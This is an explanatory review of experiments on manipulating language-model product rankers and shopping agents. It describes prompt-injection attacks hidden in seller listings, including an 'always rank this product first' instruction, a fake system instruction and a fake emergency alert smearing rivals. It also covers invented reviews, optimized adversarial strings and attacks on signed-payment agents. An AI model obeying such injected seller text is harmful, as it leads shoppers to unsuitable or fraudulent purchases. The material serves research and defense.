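A seller can also claim that a product is popular without mentioning any of its features. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, measured how often such claims lead a model away from the best product. The shopping part of their benchmark, BiasRecBench, has 200 queries with five products each. One product meets every requirement in the query, and the others are near misses. The researchers added promotional text to one of the weaker products and recorded how often the model still chose the best one:

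| Text added to a weaker product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, such as "Over 100k+ Sold" | 86.5% → 62.5% | 84.0% → 55.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71.0% |
| An invented prestigious brand | 86.5% → 76.5% | 93.5% → 84.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 84.0% |
| A flash sale or low stock | 86.5% → 84.0% | 72.0% → 72.5% | 86.0% → 68.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% |
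| An instruction to choose the product | 86.5% → 40.5% | 92.5% → 97.0% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 88.0% |

Popularity claims were the only kind that caused a large drop on all four models. The instruction badly misled Gemini 2.5 Pro but not its successor, although popularity claims still misled the newer model.

Smaller differences in the table may mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without promotional text ranged from 72.0% to 94.0% across the shopping tests, so something else also affected its choices.

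The benchmark's choice of best product is sometimes debatable. One query is for a deep stainless steel frying pan. DeepSeek-R1 first chose the benchmark's best product, a 12-inch Cooks Standard pan, for its three-layer construction and even heating. After the researchers added labels such as "Amazon's Choice" and "Best Seller" to a Vinchef pan, the model chose that pan instead, and its reasoning included the labels. But the Vinchef pan is stainless steel, 5.5 inches high and sold as a deep frying pan, so the shopper may have been happy with it.

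The near misses were deliberate, because a large difference in quality can hide a model's susceptibility. Tang, Zhang and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o on a hiring task in which the best candidate met three criteria. When the other candidates met two, an added instruction lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 61.5%. When they met only one, accuracy stayed at 99.0%, and the other kinds of added text also had almost no effect. If shopping works the same way, popularity claims mostly lead buyers to products only slightly worse than the best one. SafeGEO's results are more worrying, because products well down the reference ranking often reached the top three. Some of the difference may arise because SafeGEO's models had to piece together facts from 22 documents, while BiasRecBench's models compared five short descriptions.

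### Reviews that praise without describing

Praise can also reach the model through customer reviews. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. In a sample of 10,000 reviews, they used a language model to mark the passages that described something concrete, such as comfort, noise or delivery. These passages made up about 20% of the text. Most of the rest was general praise, emotion or recommendation, so a few more sentences of that kind would not stand out.

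The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-122B to rank the products in each of 20 categories, and targeted the lowest-ranked one. They kept its original reviews but added one sentence of empty praise to between 20% and 100% of them, for example calling the product "the best purchase I have ever made". The added sentences contained no product facts or instructions. On both models, the target rose further as the share of altered reviews increased. Chance wouldn't produce a larger gain with each increase in praise, although it might somewhat raise a product that was chosen because it came last in one run.

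Invented facts also worked. The researchers inserted false claims about relevant features into the target's reviews and measured how many places it gained, in lists that averaged 52 products:

| Share of reviews altered | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 18 |
| 60% | 28 | 33 |
| 100% | 40 | 44 |

With every review altered, a product at the bottom of a typical list would move to about 12th place on GPT-5.5 and 8th on Qwen. This large gain often wouldn't be enough to put the product on a short list of recommendations.

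An ordinary seller can't edit customers' reviews, but posting fake ones is more realistic. The title of *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) describes machine-written fakes as indistinguishable from real reviews to both people and machines. But Hou and colleagues lengthened existing reviews instead of adding new ones, so their figures don't show how many fake reviews a seller would need. A product with ten reviews would presumably need far fewer than one with thousands.

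## Agents that choose and buy

Some language models can buy products as well as recommend them. These shopping agents have tools, such as a web browser and a way to pay, that let them open product pages, compare products, pick one and place an order. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on when such agents should buy without asking, uses a prompt with five stages: recommend, shortlist, cart, checkout and purchase. The prompt instructs the agent to ask the user questions only if it has to and to buy the product if it is suitable, so a recommendation alone does not complete the task.

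A blender has to get through several stages before it sells:

P(bought) = P(found) × P(opened | found) × P(chosen | opened) × P(paid for | chosen)

Product text can affect all of them, and small gains multiply. A description that raised each of the last three probabilities by 10% would raise sales by about a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33). Because an agent buys only its first choice, experiments usually measure how often it picks a product rather than how far the product rises in a ranking.

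### A mock shop with randomized products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store with eight products on a page and had AI agents shop there. Their poster shows a sample of the data an agent can receive about each product, including its title, price, star rating, number of reviews, and any labels marking it as sponsored, scarce or the platform's "overall pick". In the sample, one toothpaste costs $35.97 and has 4.5 stars, while another costs $12.96, has 4.7 stars and is the overall pick. The first toothpaste's seller can reword its title, but that won't remove these disadvantages.

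To find out how much each field matters, the researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned the labels at random. Good products in real shops tend to have good ratings and endorsements as well, which makes the effects hard to separate. Random assignment removes that problem. The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit, which gives each product a score:

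U = position + labels + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product's own appeal

The probability that the agent picks product *i* is e^(Uᵢ) divided by the sum of e^U over all the products on the page. If a change adds *d* to the score of a product with share *p*, and nothing else changes, its new share is

p × e^d / (1 − p + p × e^d)

For GPT-4.1, the overall-pick label adds 0.80 to the score, which would raise a product's selection rate from 10% to 19.9%.

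A separate experiment tested the effect of the seller's text. An agent first shopped in the store 200 times, with the products in a new order each time. The researchers then randomly chose one of the products it had bought. They gave a second language model a screenshot of the page, the product's features and every competitor's sales share, and asked it to revise only that product's description. The prompt told the model not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The agent then shopped another 200 times, with the same 200 orderings.

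The first row of the table shows the average change in the product's share, in percentage points. For comparison, the other rows show the choice model's predictions for a product that starts at 10%.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description revised for the AI buyer | +2.7 | +5.6 | +4.8 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | +5.4 | +10.3 | +6.0 |
| Overall-pick label | +14.3 | +9.9 | +32.6 |
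| Sponsored label | −1.1 | −2.0 | −2.1 |

The new descriptions helped a product less than an extra tenth of a star in its rating would, and much less than the platform's endorsement. Position could also matter more than the description. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

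But a tenth of a star is hard to earn, while a new description costs almost nothing and leaves the seller's margin intact. By the formula above, a product with a 10% share would need a price cut of about 15% on Claude, 27% on GPT-4.1 or 19% on Gemini to gain as much as it would from the average rewrite. For a product with a 20% share, the cuts would be about 9%, 18% and 12%. These figures are rough because the price effects and the rewriting gains come from separate experiments.

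Most rewrites did not achieve this. In 75% of the combinations of product category and model, the new description made no statistically significant difference, and the average gain on Claude is only about twice its standard error. The averages depend on a few large successes:

- On Claude Sonnet 4, a toilet paper gained 15.4 points and an iPhone cover gained 9.0.
- On GPT-4.1, a mousepad gained 21.8 points and an office lamp gained 16.3.
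- On Gemini 2.5 Flash, an iPhone cover gained 23.6 points and a toothpaste gained 9.0.

The largest results in a set like this tend to be partly due to luck, so repeating the experiment would probably show smaller gains for these products.

The edited text also seems to be short. Allouah and colleagues call the changes "title edits" in their conclusion, and the sample listing on their poster has a long title but no separate description. This may explain why so many edits had no effect, although it makes the successes more impressive. The writing model also had more information than most sellers do, since it was given every competitor's share of sales with that particular agent. The writers in the earlier E-GEO experiments did not even have the shopper's request.

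Agents in this store often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others. The rewriting experiment left out products with no sales, so it doesn't show whether new text could get such a product to sell. A seller whose new text works may have to rewrite it when the agent's model changes, because Allouah and colleagues found that an update alone could drastically change market shares. All three models in the table are now more than a year old.

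### Details the agent does not look up

The mock store put the main facts about every product on one page. In many real shops, an agent has to open a page or call a tool to get them, and it may not do so. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes an experiment on this by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. They built Tool-Lab, a simulated shop in which a model has to request each detail of a product separately, so the researchers could record what it looked up as well as what it bought.

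Eight models shopped for coffee, and the researchers recorded how often they chose the lowest price per unit of weight. This requires both the price and the package size. A 250-gram bag for $8.99 looks cheaper than a one-kilogram bag for $24.99, but it costs $35.96 per kilogram. The table shows how often the models found the best unit price, on average:

| Goal | Looking up details is free | Each lookup costs a simulated $10 |
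|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and lookups cost money, the models often did not look up the package weight, or even the cents in the price, which Tool-Lab stored in a separate field from the dollars. Because that separation is artificial, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, and some models still skipped the weight.

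The fall from 89% to 29% is partly defensible. Ten dollars is a lot to pay for one fact about a bag of coffee, and a person facing that charge might sensibly buy without checking. Real assistants don't charge such fees, but they use time and computing power on every page they open, so a developer who wants fast, cheap answers may limit how much they read. The 83% in the second row is more useful to shoppers because it shows that a precise request protected them well even when checking was expensive.

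Sellers can exploit an agent that checks little by putting flattering claims in the title, which the agent reads for every product, and leaving the package weight to a page it may never open. SafeGEO found that omitting a defect worked better than lying about it, even when truthful documents about the product were already in the prompt. An agent that has to look for such documents may never see them. Tool-Lab did not test this, although Wadi and Ma also tested promotional wording. According to Nordqvist, the results don't show that a discount label reliably persuades every agent.

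Manic (2026), in *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, had nine models make a total of 6,156 purchases while Christmas shopping. The models took an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. If all nine made the same number of purchases, the other eight took the fake deal about 42% of the time on average.

With that many purchases, chance can't explain the overall rate, but the 37% applies only to the fake deals in this test and the instructions the agents had. A more believable fake would presumably fool them more often, and an agent told to find the lowest price might take a fake bargain that a more cautious instruction would have ruled out. Claude Opus may have scored zero because it recognized the fake, or because it avoids very large discounts in general, which would cost shoppers money during a real sale. Its record on genuine bargains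 would help distinguish these explanations. Cloned stores offering discounts of up to 80% have also turned up in ChatGPT's shopping results outside of tests, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*.

### A marketplace with agents on both sides

Businesses may soon have their own agents to answer shoppers' agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Microsoft, simulated such a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches the market, gets a list of names and descriptions, and decides which businesses to message. It then asks about prices and services, receives offers, and pays for one.

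One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The simulation scores her purchase as

U = V × F − P

*V* is what the meal is worth to her, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the dishes she wants. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price she pays. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable restaurant at that price leaves her $11 better off. A restaurant without outdoor seating leaves her $11 worse off, however good the food is, whereas a poor recommendation in a list would only waste some of her attention.

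#### What the sellers tried

Bansal and colleagues compared an honest restaurant description with five manipulative ones. The first cited false credentials, such as a Michelin Guide listing and a James Beard award nomination. The second claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and included an invented quotation. The third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The last two contained instructions for the agents. The basic one faked the end of the description and followed it with a fake system instruction to choose this restaurant. The strong one imitated an emergency alert, claiming that a named rival had closed because of *E. coli* and that others were under FBI investigation for credit card fraud, and told agents not to contact them.

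The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business:

| Customer's model | False authority, popularity and fear | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | 1.6 payments with the strong version, for restaurants |
| GPT-4o | More payments | Often all payments |
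| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially with authority and popularity | Often all payments |

For the first three models, the manipulative business typically received less than one payment out of three. The paper describes Gemini's 1.6 as a drop but presents it as a sign of vulnerability, so it was most likely a rise. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, also made few payments to manipulators, but only because it made few payments at all. It often quit before paying or got confused about its role.

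These results seem to contradict SIREN and SafeGEO, in which false claims worked well, including on a newer Claude model. The results probably differ because the claims here had little to do with the task. The customer needed certain dishes and amenities at a low price, and a Michelin listing provides none of those. SafeGEO's sellers claimed that the product met the customer's requirement, or left out that it didn't. No description in Bansal and colleagues' test lied about the menu or the outdoor seating, and the customer's agent could message the business to check. The wording was also crude, with slogans in capital letters that would put off many people. An agent that resists such boasting may therefore still be swayed by a plausible lie about a feature the customer asked for.

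#### Replying first

For the stronger models, the order in which offers arrived mattered much more than the descriptions, so a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by claiming awards. Every model favored the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. In its least biased setting, GPT-4.1 still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time in some settings, so the model that best resisted manipulative text was also among the worst at comparing offers.

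Descriptions still matter before any offers arrive, because the agent has little other information when it decides which businesses to message. Most models contacted only a small part of the list, no matter how long it was. Longer lists led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contact more unsuitable businesses when the list is long, then accept an early offer from one of them. If so, a vague but attractive description could attract customers the business can't properly serve, though the experiment did not vary the descriptions in this way.

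### What a signed payment proves

Agents that spend money need a way to show that the user agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching the document if anyone alters it. The user signs three documents called mandates. The intent mandate records what the user wants to buy, the cart mandate fixes the item, price and shipping, and the payment mandate authorizes the payment. A merchant therefore can't raise the price or swap the item after the user approves the cart, and everyone involved can verify what the user signed.

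The weak point is between the first two signatures. After the user approves the intent mandate, the shopping agent requests suitable products from the merchant's agent, reads their descriptions and ranks them. The protocol does not check how it does this. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a working AP2 shop and attacked it to test its security. All its agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the user always wanted outdoor basketball shoes. In the main ranking test, the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, similar to "always rank this product first".

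The product with the instruction came first in all ten trials. In ten trials without an instruction, no unexpected or irrelevant product came first. In six of the ten attacks, the top product clearly contradicted the user's wishes, for example by being the wrong brand. In the other four, it partly matched the request, so the instruction's influence is less certain. Every mandate remained valid because nobody had forged or changed anything, and the signatures proved only that the user had approved the cart, not that the agent had chosen its contents fairly.

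The 100% success rate is weak evidence about other agents. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of only about 70%, and the test used one request and one model. In the simulated restaurant market, the same model mostly ignored a basic instruction to choose a particular business. AP2 is the same whichever model the shop uses, so the result measures this shopping agent more than the protocol. The attack would have failed against a model that resists hidden instructions, even with the same signatures.

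Debi and colleagues also measured the product's rank, not completed purchases. They used the version of AP2 in which the user is present and approves each step, so a shopper who noticed the wrong brand could still refuse to sign. A less obvious manipulation would be harder to catch, because the cart contains only the shoes the agent picked, not the better pair it passed over. If the shopper regrets the purchase, the signed mandates may help the seller as evidence of consent.

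An extra check before the purchase could help. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, a second, cheaper model reads the shopper's stated concern and the product information, but not the standing instruction that tells the agent how freely it may buy. If it finds too little support for a purchase, the agent must ask the user to confirm. The second model is less likely to approve a purchase just because the user wants the job done, but it still reads product information that may come from the seller, so a false claim could mislead both models.

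## Comparing the methods, and transfer between models

CORE's text put its target first in 80.3% of trials, while the best rewrite in C-SEO Bench gained about a third of a place. The two experiments used different targets, prompts, list orders, models and measures, so these results don't show how much stronger CORE is.

### Why published results don't line up

The choice of target product alone makes a large difference to how far a method can raise it. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* always promoted the last of ten products, which could rise nine places. Puerto and colleagues promoted a randomly chosen listing, which could rise about half as many places on average. If that listing already ranked first, it could only stay there or fall.

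The choice of measure can change which of two methods ranks higher. Suppose description A moves a blender from tenth place to second, and description B moves it from second to first. A has the higher NRG, 0.89 against 0.11, but only B would be a success in a study that counts first places.

The studies also use different prompts. Bagga and colleagues told their rankers to put misleading listings last, while Puerto and colleagues asked for only five of the ten products. Some studies, such as SIREN, report the best of many attempts.

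Chance seems a smaller problem. When Bagga and colleagues reran part of their test with other random seeds and temperatures, no average gain changed by more than 0.17 places, even with only 200 requests.

### Fifteen methods in one test

Nimase and colleagues designed *GEO-BENCH* to remove these differences. They took 83 lists of 7 to 10 items each from five earlier datasets and made every item the target once, for 729 targets. Nearly all are products, but 30 are news articles, debate texts and web pages. The shopper's request always has the same form, such as "I am looking for a blender". Every LLM ranker gets the same prompt and the same ten shuffled orders of each list. The main ranker is Llama-3.1-8B, and the other three are Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

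The 15 methods are three kinds of optimized string, two kinds of added sales text and ten rewrites. For one-shot persuasion, a language model writes a short sales text in a single attempt, with no feedback. The tree search is a version of the one that Pfrommer and colleagues used, but its prompt forbids instructions to the ranker and limits the text to 60 words. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B, where even a perfect method would average only about 0.5:

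| Method | NRG | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|
| GCG string | 0.013 | 0% |
| RAF string | 0.026 | 6% |
| StealthRank string | 0.031 | 10% |
| One-shot persuasion | 0.053 | 7% |
| Rewrite: summary at the top | 0.079 | 15% |
| Rewrite: authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% |
| Rewrite: statistics | 0.090 | 10% |
| Rewrite: citations | 0.098 | 12% |
| Rewrite: quotations | 0.105 | 15% |
| Rewrite: all styles combined | 0.125 | 22% |
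| Tree search | 0.179 | 24% |

The GCG figure covers only 30 targets, because the released code produced no usable strings for the other datasets. The four rewrites missing from the table (smoother prose, simpler language, technical terms and rare words) gained 0.02 or less.

The tree search has the highest average, but its lead over the combined rewrite is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The two are practically tied on GPT-4o-mini. A seller who asks a chatbot for one thorough rewrite may therefore get most of the benefit without querying the ranker.

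The same model wrote the tree-search text and the one-shot text, and Nimase and colleagues attribute the tree search's large lead to feedback from the ranker. They are probably right, but the tree search also received information about the competing products and tried an average of 37 drafts per target, so part of its lead may come from picking the best of many drafts. Luck doesn't explain much of the lead, since 78% of the targets that reached first place during the search still ranked first in ten new orders.

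The benchmark leaves out several methods that did well elsewhere, including plain hidden instructions, listings that omit a known defect, and long arguments like CORE's. The lack of such arguments may be why tuning looks less valuable here than in *SCI-Defense*, where CORE's text did far better than one-shot rewrites. The 0.179 is therefore not an upper limit for tuned text.

### Why access to the weights did not help

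The string optimizers came last even though they had the weights of the model that did the ranking. They didn't have the test prompt, and each used its own system prompt and wording of the shopper's request. RAF also tuned its strings to make the model begin a list in JSON, a data format, whereas the test asked for an ordinary numbered list. Both the prompt *x* and the desired opening *z* in the loss function −log *p*(*z* | *x*(*s*)) therefore differed in the test. Product order can't explain the failure, because all three optimizers shuffled the products during the search.

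Nimase and colleagues suggest that a new prompt can easily disturb the effect of an odd sequence of tokens, whereas a claim that a blender's motor "outshines the competition" is more likely to keep working because it means much the same in any prompt. They did not test this explanation directly.

RAF's results also vary more between datasets than the table suggests. On the largest dataset, with 399 products, its strings gained 0.18, close to the best rewrites. On two others they pushed the target down. The benchmark gives each dataset equal weight, so 30 products in one count as much as 399 in another. If every target counts equally instead, RAF's average rises from 0.026 to 0.097, ahead of one-shot persuasion but still behind the tree search and five of the six best rewrites.

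One experiment could overturn the finding. A researcher would optimize strings on the deployed prompt itself and score them in the same way. If they beat the tree search, the weights are valuable after all, and the secrecy of the prompt was what protected the ranker. A harder version would optimize one string across many prompts, much as Kumar and Lakkaraju did across list orders:

L(s) = average over prompts P of −log p(z_P | x_P(s))

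The researcher would then test the string on a prompt outside that set. If it still worked, keeping the prompt secret would offer little protection. Secrecy is also hard to guarantee. People have extracted prompts from commercial chatbots, and Bagga and colleagues adapted their rankers' system prompts from a public collection of them.

### One set of strings, two evaluation scripts

An evaluation script is the program that builds the prompt, runs the ranker and calculates the score. To measure how much the script matters, Nimase and colleagues took strings from StealthRank's released code and scored them twice on Llama-3.1-8B, once with StealthRank's own script and once with theirs. The strings were identical both times. The figures are NRG:

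| Dataset | StealthRank's script | Shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Ragroll (real products) | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| STSData (invented products) | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| RewriteToRank (products) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer (products) | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| C-SEO Bench (mixed) | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Changing the script cut the average gain to a fifth. The gains from tree search and one-shot persuasion differ by a smaller factor, so a weak method with a favorable script can easily look better than a strong one.

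The NRG of 0.43 on the invented products is close to what Tang and colleagues reported. Their average rank of 1.46 in lists of ten corresponds to an NRG of about 0.45, if the average rank without a string is 5.5. The original result therefore seems reproducible, but only under the original conditions. This dependence on conditions may also be why StealthRank did so badly when the RAF paper retested it.

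It isn't clear which condition matters, because Nimase and colleagues changed them all at once. StealthRank's script uses the chat template of Llama-2, an older model, which puts different markers around each part of the prompt. The script also formats the product list and words the request differently, and it does not take the median over ten orders. Nimase and colleagues also made new StealthRank strings with the correct template, but these gained only 0.031, compared with 0.051 for the old ones. Optimizing with the wrong template therefore doesn't explain why the strings were weak in the shared test.

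### Transfer between rankers

Nimase and colleagues then gave the same texts to the other three LLM rankers, with the prompt unchanged. They also tried a cross-encoder, an older kind of relevance model that reads the request with one product at a time and scores how well they match, without comparing products. The table shows NRG:

| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Cross-encoder |
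|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| Combined rewrite | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.149 | 0.048 | −0.029 |
| Summary at the top | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.146 | 0.079 | 0.288 |
| One-shot persuasion | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.135 |
| StealthRank string | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
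| RAF string | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.046 |

Largely the same methods work on all four LLM rankers. The Spearman correlation between any two rankers' orderings of the methods was between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Much of this correlation comes from the wide gap between methods that work and methods that don't. The order of the best methods varies between rankers, and on Mistral the combined rewrite clearly beat the tree search.

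The size of the gain transfers much less well. The combined rewrite gained 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini and 0.279 on Mistral. The gain on Mistral fell to 0.165 when Qwen2.5-14B, rather than GPT-4o-mini, wrote the listings. Text that the tree search tuned on Llama kept nearly all of its effect on Qwen and Mistral but only about half on GPT-4o-mini.

Optimized strings had little effect to transfer, but *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* reports stronger results. It passed GCG strings made on Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. They did about as well as CORE's own strings, which put the target first roughly a third of the time. StealthRank and RAF strings generally did better, though less consistently across models. But the target was always last, so any disruption of the usual order could only help it. A random string of the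 same length would be a useful control.

The cross-encoder's order was very different, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.59 with the LLM rankers. It favored the summary, which restates what the product is and so matches the request more closely. Quotations raised the target product with every LLM ranker but lowered it with the cross-encoder. If a shop uses such a model to choose the candidates that a language model then ranks, a description full of quotations might do well in the final ranking but reach it less often. However, this is only one cross-encoder, and it doesn't measure true relevance.

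### C-SEO Bench's near-null results

Puerto and colleagues found that almost no rewrite helped, yet Nimase and colleagues found gains from six. The conflict is sharper than it looks, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini to write and to rank, with mostly the same rewriting prompts. Dividing the C-SEO Bench gains by nine, the most places a product can gain in a list of ten, puts them on roughly the same scale as NRG:

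| Rewrite, ranked by GPT-4o-mini | C-SEO Bench, Amazon goods | Shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Summary at the top | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| All styles combined | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| Quotations | 0.007 | 0.071 |
| Statistics | −0.008 | 0.048 |

Noise can't explain the gap. C-SEO Bench had 500 Amazon queries, so the average gain from quotations had a standard error of about 0.05 places. An effect as large as the one in the shared test would be about 0.6 places, which would almost certainly show up in a sample of that size.

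Part of the difference probably arises because C-SEO Bench asks the model for only five products. A blender that rose from ninth to seventh would gain two places in the shared test, but in C-SEO Bench the model would leave it out both times.

The requests also differ. C-SEO Bench's Amazon queries come from a dataset of real searches, and all the products are at least somewhat relevant to them. The shared test replaces the query with a general noun. For the items it borrows from C-SEO Bench's Amazon set, the request is for "a product", so the ranker has little besides the wording to base its ranking on. But vague requests can't be the whole explanation, because C-SEO Bench's video game queries were only search tags, which are also vague, and no rewrite gained more than a quarter of a place there.

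Many listings in the shared test are also very short. Nimase and colleagues cut one dataset's descriptions to 200 characters and used a shortened version of another. A rewrite adds proportionally more to a short listing than to a full Amazon description.

E-GEO fits this pattern. Its requests were long and its listings complete, and GPT-4o-mini's rewrites did harm. At the other extreme, Kong and colleagues used six nearly identical products, and the wording made a large difference. Style seems to matter less when the ranker has more information about the shopper and the products, but nobody has tested this by varying only the amount of detail. If this holds, C-SEO Bench and E-GEO are better than the shared test for predicting what an ordinary rewrite would do in a well-stocked shop where shoppers make specific requests.

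The two studies partly agree. Of the ten rewrites, the summary and the combined version had the largest gains on the C-SEO Bench items in the shared test, and they were the only two with significant gains in the original study. The shared test had no Claude model, so its results do not contradict the losses on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Newer commercial models

GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, is the only commercial ranker in the shared test, and the agreement between rankers seems to break down on newer models. Bagga and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write deliberately manipulative versions of 200 listings. All five rankers had the same instruction to put such listings last. These are the average changes in places:

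| Type of text | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | −3.75 | −3.93 | −3.72 | +2.46 | +3.40 |
| Invented reviews | −3.76 | −2.98 | −2.74 | +0.47 | +1.60 |
| Invented statistics | −3.27 | −1.61 | −2.22 | +1.70 | +1.75 |
| Imitation of a style that models prefer | +0.41 | +0.49 | +0.73 | +0.95 | +1.01 |

A hidden instruction raised a product's rank by more than three places on Llama but lowered it by nearly four on Claude. A seller who tuned text on an open model could therefore badly damage the product's rank on a commercial one. Imitating a preferred style was the only one of the fourteen attacks that helped on all five models.

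Kong and colleagues' results show a similar reversal with models from 2026. Across the five versions in the earlier table, the average ranks from ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have a correlation of about −0.7. Only ChatGPT read the text from web pages, so the difference between the models may not be the only cause.

Newer models can still be misled. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested twelve models with altered web pages instead of seller listings. For each of 225 products, they saved ten real search results, mostly in Chinese, and replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The invented brand appeared in none of 275 answers based on unaltered pages. With the altered pages, Gemini 3 Flash recommended it for 13.3% of products, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 40.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 for 47.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6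 for 49.8%. The most vulnerable model did so for 73.8%.

Altering only the top page misled the models for 2% to 27% of products. The same page had almost no effect on the six open models in that test when it appeared lower in the list. The invented brand's success rate also varied by product type, averaging 82% across the twelve models for restaurants and other dining options but only 23% for phones and computers, where the models already knew the real brands.

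Claude Sonnet 4.6 had resisted every attack in Chen and colleagues' search-agent trials, but those trials planted text in only one page and let the agent keep searching. Luo and Chen altered three pages out of ten, and the invented brand received all the praise that reviewers had given a real one. Which Gemini model is safer also depends on the test. Gemini 3 Flash was the easiest of thirteen models to sway in the search-agent trials and the hardest of twelve in Luo and Chen's test, so resistance to one kind of manipulation is weak evidence of resistance to another.

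Few of these experiments used the apps that shoppers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most researchers in this area send their own queries to a model's API. A consumer app adds its own search system and prompt, and StealthRank's strings lost four-fifths of their gain when little more than the prompt changed.

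## Experiments with several competing sellers

Almost every gain described so far went to one seller whose rivals left their listings unchanged. But rivals can copy a rewrite that works, and they can't all move up. In a complete ranking of ten blenders, every place one blender gains is a place another loses. An experiment with one seller therefore measures a method's benefit before anyone copies it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of 45 studies, rates the evidence that competition erodes these gains as moderate and recommends that researchers vary the adoption rate, the share of competing sellers who use a method.

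### The prisoner's dilemma

Copying can even leave all the sellers worse off than if nobody had started. Suppose a model may recommend both of two blenders, one, or neither. The table shows an invented example of how often it recommends each, with seller A's figure first:

| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 60%, 60% | 20%, 80% |
| A manipulates | 80%, 20% | 40%, 40% |

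If B is honest, A gets 80% by manipulating and 60% by staying honest. If B manipulates, A gets 40% by manipulating and 20% by staying honest. A does better by manipulating either way, and so does B. Both therefore manipulate and get 40%, although both would have had 60% if neither had. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. In general, it arises when

lone manipulator's payoff > payoff if both are honest > payoff if both manipulate > lone honest seller's payoff

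The table covers a single round, and sellers who compete repeatedly may behave differently because they can retaliate.

### Several pages with hidden instructions

Nestaas and colleagues found this pattern on live search engines in 2024. They asked Bing to choose among four invented cameras and Perplexity among four invented books, and varied how many of the four pages contained an attack. A page did better with an attack than without one, no matter how many rival pages contained one. But as more pages contained attacks, the search engines recommended all the products less often than when no page did.

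When Perplexity ran on Claude 3 Opus, it often declined to recommend anything after reading several attacks. The attacks' wording may be partly responsible, because the model can't obey them all if each one tells it to mention only one product.

The pattern recurred with five cameras, in a different Bing mode, and with real products in the list, though its severity varied by model. In the book tests, when a model recommended only one book, that book's page almost always contained an attack. A seller could therefore still hope that an attack would make its book the only one recommended, even though attackers lost out on average.

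In the plugin tests, a plugin sometimes benefited from not attacking. Claude 3 Opus normally chose a neutral plugin that collected news from many outlets. An attack by a single outlet's plugin could override that choice, but when several plugins attacked, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none.

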